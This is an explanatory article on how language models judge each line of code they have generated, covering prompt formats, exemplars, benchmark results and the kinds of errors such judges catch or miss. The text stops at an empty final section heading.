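# Line-by-line self-verification of generated code: how a language model judges each statement of its own program, and what the judgements catch

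## Programs as written-out reasoning, and why their lines need checking

In line-by-line self-verification, a language model rereads a program it has just written and marks each line correct or incorrect, often with a short reason. Each mark is a *line judgement*, and the model in its checking role is the *judge*. A developer can use the judgements to choose between several candidate programs, or to rewrite one that looks faulty. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, developed the fullest early version, for short Python programs that solve arithmetic word problems. Such programs need checking even when they run without an error.

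### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software then picks one and adds it to the text. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question gets essentially the same solution every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, different tries give different solutions, and a higher "temperature" setting raises the chance of drawing less probable tokens.

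Since each token has a probability, so does a line made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(line) = P(t₁ | question, earlier lines) × P(t₂ | the same, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | the same, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This product is the line's *generation probability*. It measures how expected the line was as text, which is different from whether the line is right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compared the probabilities a model gave its own sampled solutions, adjusted for length. The values were close together, and Wang and colleagues concluded that they were a poor way to tell the model's right solutions from its wrong ones.

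A model also writes this text in one direction, so a wrong line that it does not notice stays in place, and later lines build on it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that such models have "no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. That claim is too strong for the models of 2026, which often revise a step partway through a long answer.

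### Exemplars and chains of thought

In *few-shot prompting*, the prompt gives a few solved examples, called *exemplars*, before the new question. The model continues the pattern, and its weights do not change. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added intermediate steps to the exemplars. In an ordinary exemplar, the question might be how many tennis balls a man has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3, followed only by the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought exemplar shows before the answer that the two cans hold 6 balls in total and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight exemplars of this kind, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote out its own steps, and its score on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent.

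A model that writes out its steps can choose the wrong step, or choose the right one and get the arithmetic wrong. Arithmetic errors compound over a long calculation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that if a model got each addition right 90 per cent of the time, it would get a chain of fifty right less than 1 per cent of the time.

When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, an earlier Google model, only 8 per cent had a calculation slip as their sole fault. Another 34 per cent had slips along with more serious errors. Setting the slips aside, 16 per cent of the solutions had a number in the wrong place, 22 per cent lacked one step, and 54 per cent needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misread the question. In one solution with a misplaced number, the model was calculating a coach's hours for the year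 and multiplied her 15 hours a week by her pay of 30 dollars instead of by 50 weeks.

A calculator does not correct mistakes like that. When Wei and colleagues used one to evaluate the equations written by Codex, OpenAI's model for code, the score on the same word problems rose only from 63.1 to 65.4 per cent.

### Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) goes further than a calculator by running whole programs. In its method, *program-aided reasoning* (PAL), each exemplar pairs a question with a short Python program and leaves out the final answer. The model writes a program in the same style for the new question. The model only has to turn the question into steps, because a Python interpreter, the software that executes Python code, runs the program to produce the answer.

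With Codex this solved 72.0 per cent of the word problems, against 65.6 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting. The gap is much wider when the sums are hard. Gao and colleagues made a second version of the problems in which one number in each question became a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought prompting fell to 23.1 per cent and PAL only to 61.2. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the chain of thought was nearly identical to the one for the small-number version, so the plan had survived and the arithmetic had failed. (PAL programs also supplied most of the answer key for the harder set, which could tilt the comparison, but the 25 programs that Gao and colleagues checked by hand were all correct.)

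The interpreter accounts for most of the benefit. When Codex had to write the program and then work out the result itself, it solved 23.2 per cent of the problems, only slightly more than the 19.7 per cent it solved without any working.

The interpreter's result is "correct by construction, given the right program", as Gao and colleagues put it, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the program itself. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of *Program of Thoughts*, a method nearly the same as PAL, on questions about financial tables and text. In 47 per cent, the program had given a variable the wrong value. In 33 per cent, the values were right but the computation was wrong, and another 15 per cent had both faults. They judged the answer to be actually correct in the remaining 5 per cent. A program can still run with either fault.

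Such faults are easier to look for in programs, which set out the reasoning one step to a line, with names that tie each quantity to something in the question. Codex seems to depend on both features. When Gao and colleagues replaced the variable names in their exemplars with single letters, the score fell from 71.8 to 59.0 per cent, and when they rewrote each program as a single expression, it fell to 47.8. Those figures are for writing programs, and a model judging programs might rely on names and line breaks less, or more, but judging line by line at least requires lines that each do one thing.

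### Grace and Alex

The example from here on is a short problem from Xie and colleagues. Grace weighs 125 pounds. Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight. How much do they weigh together?

Codex wrote this program, which returns 623, the right answer:

```
grace_weight = 125
alex_weight = 4 * grace_weight - 2
answer = grace_weight + alex_weight
```

It also wrote this one, which returns 627:

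```
grace_weight = 125
alex_weight = 2
weight_multiplier = 4
alex_total = alex_weight + weight_multiplier * grace_weight
answer = grace_weight + alex_total
```

The second program adds the 2 where it should subtract it, so its answer of 627 would be correct if Alex weighed 2 pounds *more* than 4 times Grace's weight. The program runs without errors, contains every number in the question and makes no arithmetic mistake. Its answer doesn't look odd either, because it is off by less than 1 per cent. Without knowing the answer in advance, the only way to catch the fault is to compare the program with the question or work the problem again.

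### Detecting, locating and fixing

When people speak of a model "finding its mistakes", they often treat at least three tasks as one ability. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

*Detecting* means telling whether the program as a whole is wrong. Anyone with the answer key can do this for the 627 program without reading a line of it. An answer key, or any other outside source that shows whether the answer is right, is called an *oracle*. Experimenters usually have one, but users usually don't. An oracle can still miss faulty reasoning, because a faulty solution sometimes produces the right number. LaMDA was asked how many of 36 penguins are still sunbathing after a third go swimming and another third go to eat. It worked out that 12 had gone to eat and gave that as the answer, which was right only because the number still sunbathing is also 12. In a sample of 50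 right answers, Wei and colleagues found only one or two such cases (their paper gives both counts).

*Locating* an error means telling which line is wrong, which can be ambiguous. In the 627 program, the obvious candidate is the `alex_total` line, which has a plus sign where it needs a minus. But the line `alex_weight = 2` is also odd, since Alex does not weigh 2 pounds, and changing that 2 to −2 would also bring the answer to 623. Which line counts as wrong therefore depends partly on which repair one has in mind.

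The last line correctly adds Grace's weight to Alex's, but it still produces a wrong number because `alex_total` is already wrong. This is a *carried-forward error*. A judge that marks the last line incorrect has detected a real error but attributed it to the wrong line. Xie and colleagues had both Codex and GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model of 2023, score the lines of this program. GPT-4 located the error better, giving the `alex_total` line a lower score than Codex did and the last line a higher one, although its scores for `alex_total` varied a good deal over three tries. This example illustrates the task, but one program is not enough to measure how well either model does it.

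*Fixing* means producing a correct program. A judge may mark a line incorrect without knowing how to correct it. A model can also fix a program without locating the error, by discarding the program and writing another. If answers improve after a round of self-checking, the final score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the judge found the faulty lines or the second attempt just happened to be better.

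### The benchmarks

Most of the early results come from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems behind the PaLM and Codex scores above. Cobbe and colleagues had people write its 8,500 problems, each of which takes between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic. Scoring is simple because each answer is a single number. By 2023 there was little room left for improvement. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* reports that GPT-4 solved 97.2 per cent of the problems when it wrote programs, and Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that up to 2 per cent were defective. Scores of around 60 to 80 per cent from 2022 and 2023 belong to older models, but they are still useful for comparing methods on the same model.

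Coding benchmarks ask for a function instead of a number, and score it by running tests. HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If c out of n samples for a task pass, the estimate for that task is

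pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are failures. For k = 1 the whole expression comes down to c/n, the plain share of samples that pass.

The original Codex solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval with one sample per task, and a version trained further on standalone functions solved 37.7 per cent. When that version generated 100 samples per task, at least one was correct for 77.5 per cent of the tasks. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure related to the generation probability above, solved 44.5 per cent. This was better than taking a single sample, but for about a third of the tasks it selected a faulty program when a working one was available.

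MBPP, introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), is larger and easier than HumanEval. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes it as 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, each with three tests. Three tests are not many, and even HumanEval's seven or eight per task let faulty programs through. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to HumanEval, and single-sample pass rates fell by up to 19.3 per cent. Since a program counts as correct on these benchmarks if it passes the tests provided, a judge that marks a passing program incorrect is occasionally right.

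### The usual rival: taking a vote

Checking takes computing time that could instead be used for *self-consistency*, a simple method from Wang and colleagues. It samples many solutions to the same question, ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer, because correct solutions tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. The method needs no judge, extra exemplars or training. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM's chain-of-thought score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues report that the same vote over 40 programs raised PAL's score from 72.0 to 80.4 per cent.

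The vote suits word problems, where matching answers can be counted, but not coding tasks, where two correct functions may share hardly a line. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. If six out of ten programs for the Grace and Alex problem mistakenly add the 2, the vote returns 627.

Still, voting over sampled programs sets the standard that line judgements have to meet, because every token that a judge reads or writes could have gone towards another sample. Xie and colleagues report that a single PAL program on GSM8K takes about 300 tokens and a vote takes about 7,400. Their search, which judges every line, used 27,700 tokens to produce one program.

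## The prompt: how each line is questioned, and the exemplars it needs

In Xie and colleagues' method, the judge reads a question about every line of code. These questions take up several times as much text as the code, which accounts for part of that overhead. Before the program under review, the prompt gives a few exemplars in which Xie and colleagues answered the same questions by hand, and the model continues the pattern.

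### A question after every line

An exemplar starts with a word problem and the opening of a Python function. Each line of the function is followed by a comment containing the question of whether "the above line of code" is (A) Correct or (B) Incorrect, and then the answer. The answer is either the letter alone or the letter followed by "because" and a reason.

One exemplar for GSM8K is about a square piece of paper with a perimeter of 32 centimetres. A dog tears off a quarter of the paper, and the problem asks for the area that remains. This is the program, with each question cut down to its answer:

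```
perimeter = 32                                     # (A)
fraction_torn = 1 / 4                              # (A)
area_total = (perimeter / 4) ** 2                  # (A), with a reason
area_remaining = (1 - fraction_torn) * area_total  # (A)
result = area_total                                # (B), because the result should be area_remaining
return result                                      # (A), but the value of result is incorrect
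```

Each side is 8 centimetres long, so the whole sheet has an area of 64 and the remaining part has an area of 48. The program calculates both areas but assigns the wrong one to `result`. Xie and colleagues mark that line, `result = area_total`, as (B). They mark the return line as (A) because returning `result` is correct at that point, but they note that its value is wrong.

For a new problem, the judge gets the question and the program up to the line under review, and the software uses the probability the judge gives to the letter A as the line's correctness score. Without the later lines, the odd line `alex_weight = 2` in the faulty Grace and Alex program looks worse than it is, because it becomes clear only two lines later that the 2 stands for the "2 pounds less" in the question.

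The layout also has no place to mark a missing step. For SVAMP and ASDiv, two other collections of word problems, Xie and colleagues reuse the torn paper problem with a different program, which calculates the area of the full sheet but never subtracts the torn quarter. Each calculation is correct, so they put the (B) on `result = area`, the first line affected by the omission. A (B) can therefore mean that the line is wrong or that a step is missing before it.

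### Where the lettered question comes from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had used a lettered question of this kind a year earlier. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They took the probability the model gave to (A) as its estimate of the chance that the answer was right. They applied this to whole answers, such as a piece of trivia, a full written solution to a GSM8K problem or a complete function for HumanEval. Answers to which their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave more than 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Xie and colleagues instead asked the question about each line of a program.

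Answering with a letter makes the model's whole verdict one token, so a single number captures the probability of a favourable verdict. If the model could word its verdict freely, that probability would be spread over "yes", "right", "that looks fine" and other phrasings.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that, on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, the model's probabilities were better *calibrated* when it answered with a letter than when it had to write out the text of its choice. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a 70 per cent probability are right. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and the model seemed to be biased against choosing that option. An "unsure" option after each line of code might have the same problem, although judging a line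 is a different task.

This scoring method requires access to the model's token probabilities. OpenAI did not provide them for GPT-4 in early 2023, so Xie and colleagues had to average three tries when GPT-4 scored the Grace and Alex program.

### Pointing at a line or numbering it

It would take less compute to print the program once and ask for a list of verdicts, such as "line 1 correct, line 2 incorrect". But the judge would then have to keep track of which line is which, and the models of 2023 often failed at that. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 60 short Python programs for six beginners' exercises, then put 399 automatically generated questions about those programs to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the last line inside a loop 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72 per cent of the time. For the line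 where a variable first appears, they were right 63 and 93 per cent of the time.

Miscounting lines caused about a quarter of each model's wrong answers. Often the model began counting after the line that defines the function, and sometimes its numbering changed partway through an answer. Newer models may well count better than these old ones, but the counting is also easy to avoid.

One way to identify the line being judged is to put the question straight after it, as Xie and colleagues do, so that "the above line" can only mean that line. Another is to number the lines. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with the steps of maths solutions. Its prompt numbers each step, states how many there are, and tells the judge to return exactly one verdict for each. This also makes some errors easy to catch, since a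 list of verdicts of the wrong length must contain a mistake.

### Label first or reason first

In the 2023 layout, the letter comes before the word "because". By the time the judge writes its reason, it has already chosen the letter, so the reason comes too late to affect the label. (It can still affect the next one, if earlier judgements stay in the prompt. The reason for marking `result = area_total` wrong is a good clue that the returned value will be wrong too.)

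A model that gives its label first may also make up a reason to fit it. Lehtinen and colleagues asked for an answer and an explanation, and GPT-4 nearly always gave the answer first. In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, it began a sound explanation and then suddenly made a false claim that supported its choice. In one case, a loop ran from line 4 to line 7. GPT-4 answered that the loop ended on line 6, listed line 7 among the lines inside the loop, and then concluded that line 6 was the last. GPT-3.5 more often contradicted itself openly, giving a wrong answer and then a correct explanation in 8 cases. Lehtinen and colleagues also ran a small informal trial, in which results looked better when the model had to explain each option before answering.

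Still, putting the label first has two advantages. It takes less compute, because the software can read the probability of A without generating an explanation. It also gives a graded score. When the explanation comes first and the judge has written "the result should be `area_remaining`", the letter B is nearly certain to follow, so the probability mostly reflects the explanation the judge happened to write. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes this problem in judges that reason about a whole solution and then output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probability of a 1 hardly distinguished one accepted solution from another, so it was little help in picking the best of several.

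### One call per line or one for the whole program

Xie and colleagues have to question lines one at a time, because their search judges each line before Codex writes the next. With a finished program, a developer can call the model once for every line or once for the whole program.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* measures the difference on 3,400 written maths solutions, averaging 7.6 steps, in which people had marked the first wrong step. Judges receive an F1 score out of 100, which drops when they flag a sound step, name the wrong step or miss an error. The study covers both *instruction-tuned* models, which are further trained to carry out requests, and *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long working before they answer.

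Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, scored 45.0 with one call per solution and 60.0 with one call per step. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 74.5 and 79.3. The reasoning model had less to gain, perhaps because it already goes through the solution bit by bit when it gets the whole thing at once. (An earlier preview version of QwQ gained 24 points, so this isn't a firm rule.)

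More calls also use more computing time, so a fairer comparison is with judging the whole solution eight times and taking a vote. Voting raised QwQ-32B's score to 76.8, about half the gain from judging each step separately. On the GSM8K problems alone, which are the closest to those of Xie and colleagues, QwQ-32B did almost as well with the vote (81.0) as with one call per step (81.5). Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, did better with a single call per solution (83.9) than with one call per step (80.3). A single call may therefore be enough for a reasoning model checking a program of half a dozen lines, though these results are for prose, not code.

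### Three formats compared

*Learning to Check* (2024) tests both choices together, again on maths in prose. It compares three formats:

- **Whole solution, verdict only.** The model reads the full solution and names the first wrong step.
- **One step per call, verdict only.** The model sees the full solution but judges a single step, and the checking stops at the first step it finds wrong.
- **One step per call, reasoning first.** Before each verdict, the model considers whether the step's goal is useful, whether its expression fits the facts in the problem, and whether the calculation still works when done in reverse.

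The results come from *fine-tuning* (further training that changes a model's weights), so they are only indirect evidence about prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, separately on each format. Without it, the models could fail to follow the complicated prompts. Even with a simple prompt and a few exemplars, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model told right solutions from wrong ones only 54.5 per cent of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter model 59 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

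The test set had 100 right and 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, so each figure below is both a count and a percentage.

| Model and format | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions caught | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, whole solution | 61 | 83 | 36 |
| 13B, per step, verdict only | 76 | 79 | 32 |
| 13B, per step, reasoning first | 80 | 83 | 48 |
| 7B, whole solution | 84 | 63 | 28 |
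| 7B, per step, verdict only | 80 | 65 | 22 |
| 7B, per step, reasoning first | 63 | 77 | 30 |

For the larger model, reasoning before the verdict made the biggest difference to locating errors, with 48 found instead of 32. Judging each step separately without reasoning didn't help it locate errors, but did reduce false alarms, with 76 correct solutions passed instead of 61. With reasoning, the smaller model caught more wrong solutions but also rejected many more correct ones, and it did slightly worse overall than with either of the other formats.

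With 100 solutions of each kind, a gap of a few points means little. The formats' training data also differed, because the researchers looked for the best mix of right and wrong solutions for each format and ended up with far more wrong ones for the reasoning format than for the other two. That could explain some of the differences in strictness.

Checking step by step also took more model calls, an average of 4.8 to solve, check and correct a GSM8K problem, compared with 2.6 when the model checked the whole solution at once.

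### What counts as a line

Most lines in these short programs do one thing, so it is natural to ask a question after each. Loops are harder to divide. The line `for x in numbers:` does nothing by itself, and nobody can judge it without knowing what happens inside the loop. In an exemplar for TabMWP, a collection of problems about tables, the program counts the amusement parks with fewer than 40 roller coasters. Xie and colleagues treat the `for` line, the `if` line and the line that adds one to the count as one unit with one mark.

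They do the opposite with dictionaries, Python's lists of labelled values. One exemplar asks how many vegetables are in a list of groceries, and the program stores each vegetable and its quantity in a dictionary. The dictionary is a single Python statement, but Xie and colleagues ask about each entry separately: onion, garlic, yam and so on. All seven entries are correct, but the program leaves out the celery, so they put the (B) on the closing bracket, which ends the dictionary too early.

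Both decisions make sense, but a person made them by hand for a particular kind of program. Software that divides code automatically needs a rule. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* argues that splitting at line breaks, the usual rule for prose, may work badly for code. The researchers instead had another model insert markers between steps, which gave about ten steps per answer across a mix of maths, science and coding tasks.

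Splitting a solution into steps badly can produce false alarms. The researchers read 90 maths and science steps that a judge had flagged in solutions with the right final answer. In 13 per cent of them, the step was not wrong, but the text had been split in the wrong place. One flagged step ran two alternative equations together, so they looked like a single false equation.

### When a line inherits an error

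The (A) on the return line of the torn-paper program follows Xie and colleagues' usual rule that an error carried forward from an earlier line does not make a line incorrect. All six program exemplars they print end the same way, with an (A) for the return line and a note that the value is wrong.

They don't apply the rule everywhere. One of their exemplars for reasoning in prose is about a customer who buys CDs at 7 dollars each, pays 4 dollars for shipping the whole order and spends 60 dollars in total. One step wrongly adds the shipping to the price of each CD, which makes 11 dollars. The next step divides 60 by 11, which is the right operation on a wrong number. Xie and colleagues mark both steps (B) and use (A) with a note only for the final answer. Such exemplars don't give the judge a consistent rule to follow.

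Kohli and colleagues use the opposite rule in their maths prompt, where a step is incorrect if it contains an error or builds on an earlier error. Their prompt for medical reasoning doesn't mention inherited errors. *Learning to Check* avoids the question by stopping at the first wrong step.

If the plus sign in the `alex_total` line is the mistake in the 627 program for Grace and Alex, that line is the only faulty one under the usual 2023 rule, but the last line is faulty too under the 2026 rule. A judge that stops at the first error never reaches the last line. In a ten-line program where the first line is wrong and all the others depend on it, there is one faulty line under the 2023 rule and ten under the 2026 rule. Accuracy figures for line judgements are therefore hard to compare unless the judges followed the same rule.

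The 2023 rule is more useful for repair because it identifies the line that needs to change. The 2026 rule is more convenient for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, since they should need to check just the mark on the last line. Under the 2023 rule, they would have to check every mark, because the last line of a wrong program usually gets an (A).

### Writing the exemplars

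Xie and colleagues wrote the judgements by hand. They took solutions that the ordinary prompts had produced for training problems, then added a mark to each line and a reason to some. The exemplars therefore contain the sort of mistakes the model really makes. Invented faulty programs might instead contain arithmetic slips, which an interpreter already prevents.

The prompts for GSM8K, AQuA (algebra problems with multiple-choice answers), SVAMP, ASDiv and TabMWP each have five exemplars, and SVAMP and ASDiv share a prompt. The prompt for questions about dates has three exemplars, and the one for counting objects has one.

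The exemplars need both right lines, marked (A), and wrong lines, marked (B), because the model continues the pattern in its prompt. If every exemplar line were marked (A), the model would probably mark each new line (A) too, whatever the code, and likewise for (B). Including both also shows how to distinguish right lines from wrong ones, for instance that a line that inherits an earlier error can still get an (A).

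Handwritten judgements can be wrong themselves. In an AQuA exemplar, two trains are 150 and 200 metres long and 100 metres apart. They move towards each other at 54 and 72 kilometres per hour, and the question is how many seconds they take to cross. Xie and colleagues mark the program like this:

```
train_1_speed = 54 / 60                # (A)
train_2_speed = 72 / 60                # (A)
distance_between_trains = 100          # (A)
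train_1_length = 150                   # (A)
train_2_length = 200                   # (A)
time_to_cross = distance_between_trains / (train_1_speed + train_2_speed)   # (B)
result = time_to_cross                 # (B)
return result                          # (A)
```

Dividing 54 by 60 gives kilometres per minute, while all the lengths are in metres and the answer should be in seconds. The first two lines should have converted the speeds to 15 and 20 metres per second, but both are marked (A). The line that calculates the time gets the first (B), with the explanation that the distance should include the lengths of the trains. That is a mistake, but correcting it alone would change the program's answer from about 48 to about 214. The right answer is 450/35, or about 13 seconds.

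In defence of the two (A) marks, 0.9 kilometres per minute is a correct speed, and the trouble only starts when the program combines it with metres. But then the reason for the first (B) ought to mention units, and it doesn't. Seconds come up one line later, in the reason for marking `result = time_to_cross` as incorrect, although that line only copies a value. (The problem itself is faulty as well. The exact answer is 90/7 seconds, which is not among its five choices.)

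The exemplar for dates has a smaller flaw. In the problem, yesterday was 30 April 2021, and the task is to give yesterday's date. The program stores that date and then subtracts a day. Xie and colleagues rightly mark the subtraction (B), but their reason is that it is redundant, which would make it harmless, when it actually changes the answer.

It is hard to know how much such mistakes matter, because Xie and colleagues don't report whether correcting the exemplars changes the judgements. But when a prompt has only five exemplars, one that marks a wrong unit conversion as correct is a fifth of the examples the model sees.

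Models can also write the judgements. *Learning to Check* used GPT-4 to write step-by-step checks of wrong solutions, and the researchers read 50 of them before producing the rest. In 43 the check found the wrong step and explained it accurately, in 5 it found the step but explained it less well, and in 2 it missed it. That is a good rate for thousands of training examples, but a prompt with five exemplars is short enough for someone to check every line.

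### How many exemplars, and how many wrong lines

Xie and colleagues do not report testing the number of exemplars or the balance between right and wrong lines. The closest evidence on the number of exemplars comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who varied it when a model judged whole answers. Adding exemplars mainly improved calibration, and did less to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

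Kadavath and colleagues also compared 20 exemplars from the task at hand with a fixed prompt of six, three true and three false. The six were about trivia, arithmetic and filling in blanks, none involved code, and the prompt was the first one they tried. Even so, on HumanEval and GSM8K the answers the model accepted seemed to be right more often with the fixed prompt. The researchers suggest this might be because of the length of the answers in those two tasks. If so, a few short, clear exemplars could work better for judging code than many complete programs.

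*Learning to Check* directly tests the balance between correct and wrong solutions, though in training data rather than in a prompt. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 4,000 checking examples and varied how many of them contained wrong solutions.

| Wrong and right solutions in training | Wrong and right steps | Right solutions passed (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
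| 2,000 and 2,000 | 2,000 and 9,260 | 93.6 | 36.2 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 and 7,225 | 88.0 | 47.0 |
| 3,500 and 500 | 3,500 and 6,117 | 84.5 | 61.8 |
| 3,700 and 300 | 3,700 and 5,681 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| 4,000 and 0 | 4,000 and 4,990 | 46.1 | 88.1 |

An even split between right and wrong solutions produced a very lenient judge, because the model learns from individual steps and most of those steps were correct. A right solution contributes more than three correct steps on average, while a wrong one contributes a single incorrect step plus the correct steps before it. The even split therefore contained more than four correct steps for every incorrect one. The best result came with about two incorrect steps for every three correct ones.

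The six program exemplars that Xie and colleagues print, one for each prompt, have 32 marks of (A) and 7 of (B). That is almost the same ratio as in the top row of the table, even though all six programs are faulty. The table's figure of 36 per cent of errors caught can't be assumed to hold for their judge, since a few exemplars in a prompt don't work like thousands in training. Their search also compares the scores of candidate lines with each other, so a judge that scores everything too high does less damage than if it had to accept or reject each line. But the table is a good reason to count the lines of each kind when writing exemplars, and not only the programs.

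### Instructions in place of exemplars

Xie and colleagues taught Codex the task by example, but instruction-tuned and reasoning models can work from a description instead. The maths prompt Kohli and colleagues used with models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no exemplars. It defines correct and incorrect steps, explains how to judge steps that carry forward an earlier error, and requires reasoning about every step followed by a list of yes-or-no verdicts. A similar prompt for code would also have to specify what counts as a line and what to mark when a step is missing.

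They did not compare this prompt with one that had exemplars, so exemplars might still help. The written definitions did not make the judges equally strict. On the same set of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 per cent of the wrong steps but rejected 44 per cent of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 22 per cent of the wrong steps and rejected only 1 per cent of the right ones.

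A developer who can see a judge's probabilities can also adjust them by changing the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback, as most chat models are, gave badly calibrated probabilities. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate, largely fixed this on three tests. If a judge returns only yes or no, the developer can try it on programs with known errors and change the instructions if it misses too many errors or rejects too much good code.

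## How often the judgements are right, and which errors they miss

A judge can *miss* an error by passing a faulty line or program as correct, or raise a *false alarm* by marking a correct one as incorrect. Both need counting, because a judge can avoid all false alarms by always answering "correct", or all misses by always answering "incorrect". Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge Java functions. The smallest, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, passed 82 per cent of the correct functions but also 79 per cent of the wrong ones.

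### Finding the first wrong step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how well models locate errors. The test used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and completing bracket sequences. The results bear on code only indirectly, because the solutions are not programs.

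For four of the puzzles, at least three people without special training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were plain enough for a careful reader to find. (Software did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.)

Tyen and colleagues then gave the same task to five models, with three exemplars and up to three kinds of prompt:

- **Whole solution.** The judge reads everything and gives the number of the first wrong step, or says there is none.
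- **One step per call.** The judge sees the solution up to one step and says whether that step is correct. The first "no" counts as its answer.
- **One step per call, with reasoning.** The judge works through a series of checks before each verdict.

An answer counted as right only if it named the first wrong step or correctly said there was none. GPT-4 did best overall. It was right 39.8 per cent of the time when it judged whole solutions, 52.9 per cent when it judged one step per call, and 43.4 per cent when it also reasoned. GPT-3.5 Turbo never got above 15 per cent.

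Whether reasoning helped depended on the puzzle. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, its score rose from 65.3 to 90.7 per cent for tracking objects but fell from 67.7 to 10.3 per cent for logical deduction.

About 85 per cent of the solutions had a wrong final answer, which also favoured strict judges. On solutions without any error, accuracy fell considerably from the first kind of prompt to the third. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives the judge another chance to see an error that isn't there. If most of the solutions had been correct, the whole-solution prompt might have scored highest.

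They also checked whether finding an error in any step was a good sign that the final answer was wrong. A judge that called every answer wrong would score 78 on their measure. GPT-4, giving one plain verdict per step, beat that score on four of the five puzzles, but never by more than 8 points.

Reasoning models are better at finding the first wrong step. On the maths solutions used in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 75.5 out of 100 when it read each solution once. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model more than twice its size, scored 61.2. The DeepSeek model reached 82.8 when it judged each step separately eight times and took a vote, which required about 60 calls for an average solution. The tasks and scoring differ from those of Tyen and colleagues, so comparing the two sets of scores gives only a rough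 measure of progress since 2023, but the gap between the two kinds of model in 2025 is large.

### Naming the faulty lines in code

Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, tested the same skill on Java code. They gave four models a faulty file and asked for the faulty lines, without running the code. HumanEval-Java has 163 short programs into which people had put bugs, and Defects4J has 395 real bugs from open-source projects. An answer counted as an exact match only if it listed all the faulty lines and no others.

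On the short programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an exact match in 52.9 per cent of single tries, and the other three models (GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) did so in 38 to 46 per cent. On the real projects, no model got above 5 per cent from the code alone, but with a bug report they got between 10 and 18 per cent. A model checking its own short program is closer to the short-program case, but it has no bug report.

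Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a list with one extra line scores zero. On the short programs, an average of 71 per cent of the lines GPT-4.1 mini named were faulty, and it found 78 per cent of the faulty lines. PMD, a conventional tool that checks Java code against fixed rules, found about 2 per cent of them.

Asking a model the same question again does not reliably show whether its answer is right. Xiao and colleagues asked each model each question 13 times. For the typical short program, GPT-4.1 mini named the same lines every time, although it was right in less than half of its tries.

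Every file in this study contained a bug, so the study measures how well models locate bugs but not how often they raise false alarms on correct programs. The models also did not introduce these bugs themselves.

### Passing wrong programs

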